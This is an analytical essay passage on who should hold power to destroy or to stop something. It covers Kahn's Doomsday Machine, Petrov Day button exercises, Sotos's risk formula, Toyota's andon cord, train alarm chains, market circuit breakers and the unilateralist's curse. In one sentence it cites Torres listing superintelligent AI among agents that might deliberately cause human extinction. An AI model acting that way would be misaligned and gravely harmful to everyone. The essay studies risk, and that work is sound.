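Two of Kahn's criteria also conflict. The machine is inexorable because no frightened or merciful person can stop it, but this also means that nobody can correct it. The false alarm of 1983 would not have set it off, because its sensors responded only to explosions. A coding error might have, and there would have been no duty officer to question it.

Kahn also objected that many people would consider the machine the greatest provocation short of an attack, and that the other side would want one too. He illustrated this with a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, whose owners would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts and threaten to end the world over any violation. The Soviets would rush to publish their own list. The first item on each list would presumably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine, and everyone would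 die the first time the two sides disagreed over the wording.

Kahn had worried that some overenthusiastic colonel would order the device. In two years of briefings, he found that senior officers and civilians rejected it, but that it attracted a disquieting number of scientists and engineers. He also asked people to choose between two less extreme forces. One was secure against accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack, so it might fail to deter one. The other was invulnerable but carried a 1% risk of accidental war. Most people preferred the first, Wohlstetter (2010) reports in *Herman Kahn*.

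The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* added another problem, which is that a secret deterrent is as dangerous as an announced one but deters nobody. In the film, the Soviet Union has switched on a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when an American general sends his bombers. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, recalls that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built such a system or would build one.

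Some deterrents may still pass the test. Kahn argued for forces that leaders could control and whose failure people could survive. But a threat is easier to doubt when its owner can hold it back, which tempts leaders to give up that control. Kahn illustrated this temptation with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It can be rational for a driver to commit irrevocably to driving on, even though carrying out the commitment would be irrational if the other driver did the same. If both make this commitment, they crash. Proposals for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects carry a milder version of this risk.

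Some people hope to keep the threat without ever meaning to carry it out. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny distinguishes those who think some uses of nuclear weapons could be legitimate from those who would keep the weapons while believing it wrong to use them. A leader who secretly believes it wrong will never order a launch, which removes one source of mistaken launches. But the crews still have to train as though the order might come, or an enemy will notice that the threat is empty, so a crew that receives a forged order could still launch.

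### Keeping something out of the wrong hands

Another reason for a group to hold the power to destroy something dangerous is to keep it from a thief or an enemy. This can be a good reason when the thing has little value apart from its danger. Suppose a laboratory keeps samples of a lethal virus and can incinerate the freezer if armed men break in. Burning the samples by mistake would set back some research, but failing to burn them during a real break-in could lead to many deaths, so the incinerator may easily be justified.

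The argument for a power to destroy is weaker when the asset is valuable to its owners. False alarms are more common than thefts, so the group could lose a great deal to protect itself from an unlikely theft. An enemy who only wants the group to lose the asset might not need to steal it, because a convincing fake raid would make the guards destroy it. Locking the asset down is often a better first response, since the group can unlock it later.

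Destroying an object doesn't destroy the knowledge of how to make another. Bostrom notes that spies inside the American atomic bomb project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, but that without them it would have succeeded within another year or two. A delay that long could matter a lot in a war, but a group should count it as a delay when it estimates the harm averted.

### Using a button to prove trust

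The Petrov Day organisers' third reason was that holding a destructive power without using it might show that people can trust one another. A day without a launch is weaker evidence of this than it seems. If each of 200 holders had a 1.5% chance of pressing the button that day, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody pressed it. So even if all 200 had read their messages and felt free to press, the organisers could only conclude with reasonable confidence that the chance per person was below roughly 1.5%.

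Most people would want much stronger proof before giving 200 strangers control of a real weapon. Showing in the same way that the daily chance was below one in a million would take about three million person-days without a press, or 41 years for a group of 200, with the weapon live throughout. A button that does little damage provides the same statistical evidence with less risk, although, as the forum exercises showed, people may not take it seriously.

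### Who would want to press it?

Nobody in the examples so far has wanted destruction for its own sake, but philosophers have long imagined people who might, beginning with someone who means well.

In 1958 R. N. Smart used such a case to argue against negative utilitarianism, the view that morality requires only that we reduce suffering. The philosopher Karl Popper had suggested aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. *Negative Utilitarianism*, Smart's paper, describes a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people will certainly suffer if humanity continues, and using the weapon would prevent that suffering without causing any, so negative utilitarianism seems to give the ruler a duty to use it. Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought the conclusion wicked.

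The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made a similar argument against his own moral theory in 1955, and philosophers are still debating it. Tabatabaei (2026) reassesses Smart's version in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*. Knutsson (2019) replies that people who reject negative utilitarianism for this reason often adopt a theory with the same problem.

Knutsson mainly criticizes traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace us with other beings, perhaps sentient machines, with slightly greater total well-being. A traditional utilitarian should apparently do it, even if Earth were already a paradise without suffering, as long as the replacements would be happier still. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, because we sometimes think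 it right to kill to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker.

A natural objection is that a weapon that only destroys is much more plausible than one that also supplies happier replacements. A traditional utilitarian holding Smart's weapon could refuse to use it as long as the future looked good on balance. Knutsson replies that advanced AI, which he considers one of the more likely causes of extinction, might create vast numbers of sentient beings. He adds that a negative utilitarian might also have good reason not to use the weapon, because wild animals would go on suffering after humans died, and another intelligent species might evolve and spread suffering through space.

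Utilitarians can also reply that people do more good by following firm rules against killing than by calculating each case. Knutsson doubts that this helps either theory, because if killing everyone could be right in some situation, then somebody, perhaps a president, ought to be prepared to do it. His argument compares the two theories and doesn't show that either avoids this problem. Screening out candidates who hold one unpopular philosophy would therefore leave others whose principles could, in some circumstances, require them to press the button.

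In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres classifies dangerous people by asking who would deliberately press a doomsday button if everyone had one within reach. To cause human extinction deliberately, a person would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. That rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to rule or change the world and so need it to continue. It also rules out most suicide bombers, who die for a group they expect to survive them.

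The remaining candidates fall into five categories: superintelligent AI, individuals with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres thinks rogue states are unlikely to seek extinction but could permanently ruin civilisation. The test also separates people within a category. Torres guesses that the Columbine school shooters would have pressed a button that killed everyone. Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society, would probably have wanted a button that ended technology but left humanity alive. A later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts agents by their aims, which range from killing a large part of the population to causing extinction.

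These are guesses about what people would have done with a weapon they never had. Wanting to kill classmates is different from wanting to kill everyone on Earth, and Torres found no notable religious group that combined mass suicide with a wish to destroy humanity. The test is more useful for ruling people out than for predicting who would press the button.

It also can't deal with accidents. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) supposed that 500 people out of ten billion had a doomsday button, and that each had a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in a decade. The chance that all 500 avoid a mistake is 0.99^500, which is less than 1%, so civilisation would almost certainly end within ten years even though nobody wanted it to. The same paper suggests that more intelligent people might have fewer accidents, but *Agential Risks* points out that humans, the cleverest species, have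 also created most of the dangers they now face.

### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom raised a similar worry by asking what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but students would work it out. Banning glass would also fail because shards would remain everywhere, and people would soon begin destroying cities.

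Bostrom calls the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if they would lose a great deal themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". He expects some to act out of hatred, delusion or a wish for revenge, some to extort money, and a few just to see what would happen. The EA Forum user who pressed the launch button in 2021 did so out of similar curiosity. With billions of people in the world, some will have even very rare motives. The first explosion would also give other people the idea.

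The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still ruin civilisation. Bostrom expects that if any ordinary person could build a bomb that destroys one city, hundreds would do it, and together they would ruin civilisation. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make and produced a small explosion, most cities might survive. But if five people working for a year could make a disease that killed billions, one team would be enough. He counts civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's population dies or if economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, told Ellsberg in 1982 that such bombs could not kill "more than a quarter" of humanity, but that limit is well above Bostrom's 15% threshold.

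Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological progress will at some point produce a technology of this kind, making devastation extremely likely unless societies become much better at preventing individual crimes or at governing themselves globally. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to know that it is true.

Danger can also come from a few ordinary people with strong incentives. If only one in a million potential attackers would launch a nuclear first strike, a handful of leaders with that ability pose little risk. But if striking first is the only way to survive, a normal leader might do it, and screening out the apocalyptic residual would not help much.

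Bostrom's remedies include extensive surveillance, but also narrower steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people need access to the machines that make it. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, would rather reduce the number of people who want to do harm, by deradicalising them, and would also identify in advance which technologies are dangerous. His approach seems less intrusive, but it would have to be extraordinarily successful, and it would not prevent accidents.

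### How long until somebody presses

John Sotos, a doctor with the California National Guard, calculated how quickly a civilisation would end if some of its members each had a button that could destroy it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) assumes a fixed number of button holders, *n*, each with the same small chance, *p*, of pressing in any year.

The chance that one holder gets through a year without pressing is 1 − *p*. If the holders act independently, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *y* years, the civilisation's chance of survival is that number multiplied by itself *y* times. When *p* is small, this is very close to *e*^(−*npy*), which is the survival curve for a disaster that strikes at a steady rate of *np* a year. The expected time until the first press is therefore about

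*1 / (n × p).*

If a thousand holders would each press the button once in 100,000 years, one of them will press it about once a century. The median time to the first press is shorter than the average, at about 0.7/(*np*), because a few lucky civilisations last a very long time.

| Holders | Yearly chance for each | Expected time | Even chance of a press by | 1% chance of a press by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
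| 2 | 0.00035 | 1,400 years | 1,000 years | 14 years |
| 500 | 0.001 | 2 years | 17 months | 1 week |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1,000 years | 700 years | 10 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 years | 7 years | 5 weeks |

The row with two holders is Sotos's version of the present, in which only the American and Russian leaders can end civilisation. The row with 500 is Torres's example, converted to years. Sotos's figure of a million holders comes from an imagined future in which hospital staff around the world design viruses to treat cancer. One press per holder in a billion years would require extraordinary restraint, which Sotos thought perhaps impossible given human nature. Even at that rate, a million holders would have a 1% chance of ending civilisation within ten years.

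The formula is correct for the world he describes, but several of the assumptions matter a lot.

Sotos assumed that every press of the button works. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the expected survival time would be a hundred times longer. An earlier model by Joshua Cooper shows how much the result also depends on assuming that a single attack kills everyone. Cooper gave each of ten billion people a 1 in 10 million chance per year of launching an attack, and supposed that each attack killed about half the population. Humanity lasted an average of 8,000 years. With the same starting numbers, Sotos's formula gives about nine hours, because the first attack kills everyone. But Cooper's starting numbers imply a thousand attacks a year at first, so for most of the 8,000 years only a small population would presumably be left.

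The number of holders is also mostly conjecture. Sotos counted about 1.56 million people who had written scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, nearly 180,000 of whom had written at least five. He treated them as people who might be able to use some future method. But making and spreading a disease that ends civilisation is much harder than writing papers on genetics, and he accepted that only people who can do both should count as holders.

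Sotos kept *n* and *p* constant. If the number of holders grew by 2% a year, the 700 years in the third row would shrink to about 135. Better defences would lengthen it. Sotos replies that each new form of attack might need its own defence, and that a vaccine helps only if people make and distribute it before the disease spreads. These are fair points about biology, but they don't justify a constant rate. His model also leaves out near misses, which people learn from.

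Assuming that holders act independently is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose 1,000 holders each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing in a given year. If they act independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one presses. If their only source of error is a hoax that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of fooling all of them at once, the chance is 0.1%. All 1,000 would then press, but the presses after the first make no difference. A hoax is still dangerous if it comes on top of the mistakes people would make anyway.

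The treatment of uncertainty has a bigger flaw. Sotos argues that allowing *p* to vary around its average would only make survival less likely, so his results are a best case. This is true when *p* differs between holders in the same civilisation, since a single person determined to press can end it at once, but not when the rate for the whole group is unknown. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, the average is 0.1%, for which the formula gives 1,000 years. But the expected survival times in the two cases are 10,000 years and about 530, which average nearly 5,300.

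That undermines his most dramatic result. To explain why astronomers see no other civilisations, Sotos calculated that if a million holders each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying their civilisation, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would survive for 56,000 years. This result depends on every civilisation having the same risk. If half of them had the lower rate in the example above and half the higher one, about one in 540 would survive that long.

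*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) instead uses the fact that nobody has contacted us to derive an upper limit of about 5,000 years on the typical lifespan of a technological civilisation. The limit depends on optimistic assumptions about how readily intelligent life appears, and civilisations could last longer if it is rarer. The limit also doesn't show whether a power to destroy is what ends civilisations, since they might fall silent for many other reasons.

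### The case for having no button

Some participants in the Petrov Day exercises thought everyone else had drawn the wrong lesson from 1983. They believed it showed that there should be no button. They admired Petrov, but thought it a tragedy that so many lives could depend on the restraint of someone like him.

Sotos's formula gives this view some support. As long as there are holders and each has some steady chance of pressing the button, someone will eventually press it, and choosing better holders only delays this. Kahn made the same point about accidental nuclear war in 1960. He admitted that nobody could estimate the chance realistically, but said that even 1 in 100 a year would be unsatisfactory, because eventually somebody would have to change the situation or expect a war.

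Kahn thought the arms race was dangerous but not pointless. He did not conclude that his country should disarm, because giving up its weapons might invite an attack. He also thought complete disarmament was impractical because, as Wohlstetter quotes him, it would be "child's play" for a nuclear power to hide hundreds of bombs. Whoever cheated would have an enormous advantage if the agreement collapsed.

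This is a strong objection to giving up a weapon that rivals already have or could build quickly. It is a much weaker reason to create one that nobody else has. A forum that deletes its launch button does not become more vulnerable to anyone. Nuclear states are in a harder position, but they can still reduce the number of people able to start a war and the chance that any of them will. Halving either has the same effect in Sotos's formula.

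A group that decides against a button can usually change its mind later, but it can't undo the destruction if a button is wrongly pressed. The exception is a button that takes so long to build that the group would have to start before it knew of any need. Kahn could easily imagine a country in a crisis desperately wishing it had a Doomsday Machine, and he was glad that the crisis would be over before the country could build one.

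## Whether a group should hold a power to stop

Many institutions let almost anyone stop a valuable operation, even though they would never let one person destroy it. A car worker can stop an assembly line, and a passenger can stop an express train. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, mention an older example from aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking crew could suspend operations.

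The argument for giving a group the power to stop is that people can undo a stop. A worker who halts a production line for nothing delays it by a minute or two, but if she has to find a manager before she can stop a real danger, someone may lose a hand in the meantime. The people closest to a danger also tend to see it first, so it makes sense to put the control within their reach.

How sure should she be before she stops the line? Let *F* be the cost of a false press and *M* the cost of a missed one, and suppose she thinks there is a chance *p* of real danger. On average, stopping costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and carrying on costs *p* × *M*. Stopping is better whenever

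*p > F / (F + M).*

If missing a real danger does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, a worker should stop the line once she thinks the chance of danger is above 1%. If the control destroyed something, so that using it needlessly did as much harm as missing a real danger, she would need to be more than 50% sure the danger was real. With the 1% threshold, most stops may turn out to be needless, but the company should still want them. A stop also gives people time to find out whether the danger is real, whereas they would learn this too late if they had already destroyed something.

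Even a stop does some harm. When a train is stopped, passengers miss connections, and the railway can't undo that. If thousands of people can stop things, these small harms add up. A stop button, like a destruction button, is therefore justified only if its benefits outweigh its harms.

### How the andon cord works

The best-known open stop control is probably Toyota's andon cord, a rope or button within reach of each worker on the assembly line. *Andon* is a Japanese word for lamp, and the system's lamps are on an overhead signboard with a number for each workstation. Toyota's first andon was on an engine machining line, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026).

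Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains that pulling the andon cord usually stops nothing, and that when the line does stop, most of the factory keeps running, contrary to popular accounts that any worker can stop the whole factory. Toyota's own descriptions vary. Toyota UK's *Andon* says that a pull automatically halts production, but when a reader pointed out that the company's Kentucky plant said otherwise, Toyota replied that both accounts were essentially correct.

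Suppose a worker finds that a seat belt fitting is wrong. She pulls a cord, which sounds an alarm, turns on a yellow light and shows the team leader where to go. The line keeps moving towards the next "fixed position", where everyone finishes a cycle of work, so the team leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to reach her and help. If they fix the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again, the light goes back to green and the line never stops. Otherwise the light turns red and the line stops at the fixed position.

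The delay also lets the other workers finish their current jobs before the line stops at the fixed position. Interrupting them halfway through could lead to mistakes such as incorrect assembly, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon*.

A stop affects only one segment of the line. The next segment can continue for a while because small stocks of partly built cars sit between segments, totaling no more than about 10 minutes of work. Restarting takes longer than it might seem because the workers have to get back into step, like a queue of cars when a traffic light turns green. When no one is calling, the team leader is supposed to investigate what caused earlier calls and prevent those problems from recurring.

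This design limits the harm from false presses by separating the call for help from the halt. If a worker is wrong, her team leader makes a short, unnecessary walk, and the line stops only if the two of them can't resolve the problem. The design works only if someone is free to respond. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) reports that Toyota had about one team leader for every eight workers. During the visit it describes, workers pulled the cords almost constantly, and the visitors saw the line stop once.

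Dangerous machines usually have their own emergency stops that act at once, because half a minute would be far too long if a machine had caught someone's sleeve.

### Why people leave the cord alone

*The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007) reports that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled similar cords twice a week. A virtual tour described by Gemba Academy, a training company, gives a much higher figure for the Kentucky plant, 5,000 pulls a day. The two Toyota counts may come from different years or cover different kinds of call, but better work at Ford can't explain a gap as large as either count implies.

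Schifferes attributed it to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Jeffrey Liker, who has written widely on Toyota, later gave Lean Blog a more complicated explanation. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and had created team leaders to answer the calls. Then its finance department announced that it would compare the plant with one without team leaders, and might abolish the role if it didn't prove worthwhile. Liker thinks the approach would have succeeded with more time, though he admits he can't prove it.

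A worker's own stakes may be very different from her company's. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) points out that pulling the cord lights a lamp over her station and brings a supervisor at once. If she does nothing, the defect turns up later, somewhere else, and probably won't be traced to her. Her private *F* is therefore embarrassment or worse and her private *M* is close to zero, so she will pull the cord only when she is almost certain there is a defect.

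The same problem affects stop-work authority, a policy common in oil, chemicals and construction that lets any worker halt a dangerous job. The United Steelworkers' guide *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022) defines it as a right to stop unsafe work until someone has thoroughly investigated the hazard and dealt with it. *Stop Work Authority*, from the US oil industry's trade body, API, goes further and tells workers they should stop work if they think conditions are unsafe.

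Many workers who have the authority to stop work don't use it. A survey in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* found that many employees feared retaliation if they did. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, lists other reasons that workers give, including being new to the crew and hearing from colleagues that they have always done the job this way. Stopping work is easier for someone senior. Routh (2016), in *Sounding off to stop the hurt*, tells of a superintendent at a Texas plant whose crew was about to weld within four feet of a gas leak. The plant's staff put a wet blanket over the leak and called it safe, but he refused to let his six workers start.

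A written policy can even make the worker's position worse. Havinga and colleagues note that companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which lets the company hold them responsible if they carry on and someone gets hurt.

Their own study found a workplace where people often stopped jobs. One researcher spent three months at a water company and went out with six repair crews. Operators working alone handed at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew, and somebody stopped a job on more than half of the days he observed. Crews stopped because another crew had better tools or more people, or because the job would outlast the shift. They rarely thought of this as a safety decision, and nobody asked them to justify it.

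The company's safety checklists had much less effect. Most crews said some items were impossible to meet, and they carried on because the next crew would have faced the same conditions. The researcher saw only one case of a crew stopping because of a checklist requirement. The job was inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer, whom the company could actually provide.

Havinga and colleagues conclude that organisations should focus less on training workers to be assertive and more on giving them another way to get the job done. This is persuasive for leaking pipes, but the researchers counted any unfinished job as a stop, and passing a job to a crew with a bigger digger takes less courage than telling a supervisor that his plan is dangerous. They also studied only ten operators at one company.

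Still, it agrees with the factory evidence on several points. Operators stopped when they were tired because they knew that others had done so without punishment and that people would take them seriously, even if help couldn't come immediately. Lean Blog describes the opposite at a hospital, where the "stop the line" system sent staff to an email inbox or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. It recommends treating a false alarm as a good catch, and says the real test comes when the same worker has been wrong twice in a row. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these factors matters, but a worker who expects a reprimand for an honest mistake has a reason to wait until she is sure.

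### Passengers who stop the train for themselves

Railways have the opposite problem, because a passenger who stops a train may gain from it while everyone else waits. Parliament anticipated this in Britain and Ireland. One section of the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868* required companies to give passengers a way to alert the crew and punished anyone who used it "without reasonable and sufficient cause". The duty covered only trains that ran more than 20 miles without stopping, presumably because help was never far away on other trains. Ireland's *Railway Safety Act 2005* still uses the same phrase and sets a maximum penalty of a €3,000 fine, a month in prison, or both.

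Indian trains have an alarm chain. In 2019 the Railway Protection Force, which polices the network, recorded 55,373 incidents of chain pulling on 46,223 trains, about 150 incidents a day, and arrested 45,784 people, according to RailPost's *RPF Saved 495 Lives, Seized 1.5 Lakh Tickets Worth 73 Crores*. Indians make roughly 8 billion train journeys a year, so there was about one incident for every 145,000 journeys. Almost everyone left the chain alone, but so many people could reach it that the railway still had a serious problem.

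Officials say passengers pull the chain because friends are running late or because they want to get off where the train doesn't stop. In October 2025, a man stopped the Mangala Express to fetch a phone he had dropped out of the window, according to Konkan Railway's *Case Registered for Misuse of Alarm Chain Pulling on Mangala Express*. Konkan Railway's *Passengers Apprehended for Unauthorised Alarm Chain Pulling on Train No. 12742* describes how officers lay in wait on another train that December and caught 31 people after someone pulled the chain and a crowd climbed down between stations.

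The legal penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine of 1,000 rupees, or both. Lawgist's *Needlessly interfering with means of communication in a train* gives the minimum as a 500-rupee fine for a first offence and three months in prison for a second. In practice people pay little more than the minimum, as the totals in Konkan Railway's *Crime Figures* (2026), Eastern Railway's *Crime Figure of Railway Act 1989 in Different Section* (2025) and Free Press Journal's *Central Railway Registers Over 11,000 Cases Of Alarm Chain Misuse* show.

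| Railway and period | People arrested or prosecuted | Average fine (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Konkan, 2024 | 103 | 606 |
| Konkan, 2025 | 222 | 621 |
| Eastern, 2024 | 1,074 | 612 |
| Eastern, January to July 2025 | 854 | 612 |
| Central, April 2023 to June 2024 | 9,657 | 655 |

A passenger who pulls the chain to recover a phone may find the average fine of about $7 worth paying. The Konkan figures show no prison terms for chain pulling in either year. In Lok Sabha's *Chain Pulling* (2014), a member of parliament asked whether the government would toughen these "lenient" provisions, and the minister answered that it had no such proposal.

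Arrest figures alone don't justify higher fines, because they include only some of the false presses and none of the missed ones, such as when a passenger smells smoke but hesitates because she can't afford a fine. The figures also depend on how hard the police look. If Konkan Railway counted all 31 people from the December ambush, that one operation explains about a quarter of its rise in arrests between 2024 and 2025. The old wording about reasonable cause punishes the man with the phone and spares someone who honestly mistook steam for smoke. It is a sensible compromise as long as passengers trust the courts to tell the two apart.

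### Stock markets that race towards the button

A trading halt affects people before it begins. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount. No official has to decide, because the fall in prices triggers the halt, and everyone who sells pushes prices a little closer to that point.

American regulators and exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which pause trading, after the crash of October 1987. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, a pause was meant to give brokers time to contact their clients and get new instructions or more money to back their positions. The opposing worry was that people who expected a halt would trade early to avoid it.

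China tested this in January 2016. Under its new rule, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, trading paused, and the loss reached 7% within minutes of reopening. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, including the 15-minute pause. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day.

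Traders who saw the index near the 7% limit knew that they might soon be unable to sell until the next day. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes this as the magnet effect, in which people who fear being trapped place hasty orders at bad prices and help push the market towards the limit. The rule was not the only cause of the selling, because investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

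The US halts of March 2020 went much better. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index didn't reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. One likely reason is that the US thresholds were further apart. When trading resumed in China, a further fall of two percentage points would shut the market for the day. American traders were six points away from a second short pause and 13 from a full closure, so they had less reason to rush to sell.

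Evidence from two countries is limited, and the wider research is divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus on whether limits speed trading up or calm it down. Researchers found a magnet effect in Korean shares, but in US treasury bond futures, prices tended to turn back as they neared the limit. The magnet effect is hard to measure because a price close to its limit has usually been falling fast already and might have kept falling without any rule.

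Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers and some of the largest losses in 1987, but countries with more volatile markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules.

Whether a halt helps probably also depends on why prices are falling. In a computer simulation, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that a halt could limit the damage when mistaken orders drove down the price of a single share. The paper warns against applying this result to a whole index, and cites evidence that traders hurry to sell as an index nears the level that triggers a halt. A pause gives people time to notice a typing error, but it helps much less when traders have good reason to sell.

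Other stops could cause the same kind of rush. For example, AI companies might hurry to finish training their models if they expected a halt. The danger is greatest when people can see the stop coming and expect to lose by being caught in it. Assembly workers have no such reason to rush before someone pulls the andon cord.

### When an open stop becomes dangerous

All of these systems rely on stops being short. If power to an aluminium smelter fails for several hours, the metal can freeze in its cells, and restarting the plant may take months. A needless stop might do as much harm as the accident it was meant to prevent. In that case, by the earlier formula, a worker should wait until she is more than 50% sure that an accident is coming, and the company would be unwise to put the switch within everyone's reach.

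Stopping can also create hazards. The water crews disliked leaving a job once they had dug a hole, because they would have to either fill it in, so that the next crew had to dig it out again, or leave it open, where someone could fall in. They felt more pressure to continue when customers had no water. A burning train should usually leave a tunnel before it stops, so some railways let the driver override a passenger's alarm until the train reaches a safer place. Restarting can be dangerous too. The 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery happened while workers were starting up a unit after maintenance.

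The third danger is extortion. Suppose a halted factory loses $10,000 an hour. If its owner can restart it in three minutes, a threat to press the button is worth at most $500 to a blackmailer, unless he can press it repeatedly. If the blackmailer alone can release the stop, and the owner would need a week to restart the factory without him, the threat is worth up to $1.68 million.

In May 2021, hackers locked some of the office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down itself as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

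An owner can weaken such a threat by letting someone other than the presser end the stop, and by being able to identify people who press repeatedly. Requiring several people to approve each stop would also make blackmail harder, but it would bring back the delay that an open control is meant to avoid. Managers may have a milder form of this worry about stop-work authority, since workers could use it as leverage in a pay dispute. The steelworkers' definition offers some protection, because the right to stop lasts only until someone has investigated and dealt with the hazard, which other people can check.

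## How many people should hold the button, and how many must agree

Suppose any one of *N* holders can press the button alone, and each has the same small chance, *p*, of pressing wrongly on some occasion. If they decide independently, as in Sotos's model, the chance that at least one presses is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.*

The first LessWrong exercise had 125 holders. If there was a 50% chance that at least one of them would press the button, each holder's chance of pressing it, *p*, was about 0.55%. With 275 equally reliable holders, as in the second exercise, the chance of a press rises to 78%. Ben Pace's forecasts instead fell from 40% to 20%, which makes sense only if he thought each holder in the second group was about five times less likely to press. To give 100 people a button and keep the total risk at 1%, a group needs each of them to have a *p* of about 0.01%, and it is hard to see how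 anyone could check that.

### Why well-meaning people press too often

The formula doesn't show where *p* comes from. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that *p* can be large even when every holder is sensible and wants the best for everyone.

In the model, an action has a true value, which is positive if the action would do more good than harm. Each holder sees only this value plus a random error of their own, and acts if the total is above zero. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one and an average of zero, so no holder leans towards or against acting.

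If the true value is −1, a holder acts wrongly only when their error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. With four holders, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.841⁴, or about 50%. With ten, it is 82%.

The four holders' average estimate would usually be close to the truth. But the holder with the highest estimate decides what happens. The largest of four such errors averages just over 1, which is enough to make a harmful action look harmless about half the time. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

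At least one holder will almost always take an action that is worth doing. If the action's true value is +1, nothing happens only if all four holders are too pessimistic, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 1,000.

Bostrom and colleagues give Australia's rabbits as a real example. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. It is a good illustration, though nobody knows how many of Austin's neighbours had considered importing rabbits and decided against it. If none had, the harm came from one man's mistake and not from the number of people who could act.

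### Talking, hesitating and deferring

The simplest remedy is for the holders to share what they know before anyone acts. This isn't always possible, because they may not know who the other holders are, or the disputed action may be to release a secret, which makes it risky to discuss. Holders can also hear the same facts and still disagree.

Holders who can't talk to each other can demand stronger evidence before acting. A holder's decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others have presumably all seen reasons not to. So a holder who finds the action slightly worthwhile should suspect that they are mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the threshold for acting when the true values of possible actions also follow a normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A lone holder should act on any estimate above zero, each of two holders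 only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

With four holders and a bar of 1, the harmful action worth −1 goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%, but the group misses a good action worth +1 about 6% of the time.

Holders can also keep their own opinions but let an existing law, a majority vote, or even the tallest holder decide. The paper calls this "comply in action, defy in thought". Letting the tallest holder decide helps, even though height doesn't make anyone wiser, because the group no longer acts on its most mistaken estimate. If a vote is impossible, each holder can imagine one and act only if they expect a majority to agree. In 1974, American microbiologists voluntarily stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the following February had agreed on safety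 guidelines.

For five holders, the model gives these results:

| Rule | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Good action (+1) doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts on an estimate above 0 | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone acts on an estimate above 1.13, the best bar for five | 8% | 5% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone shares estimates and acts on the average | 1% | 1% |

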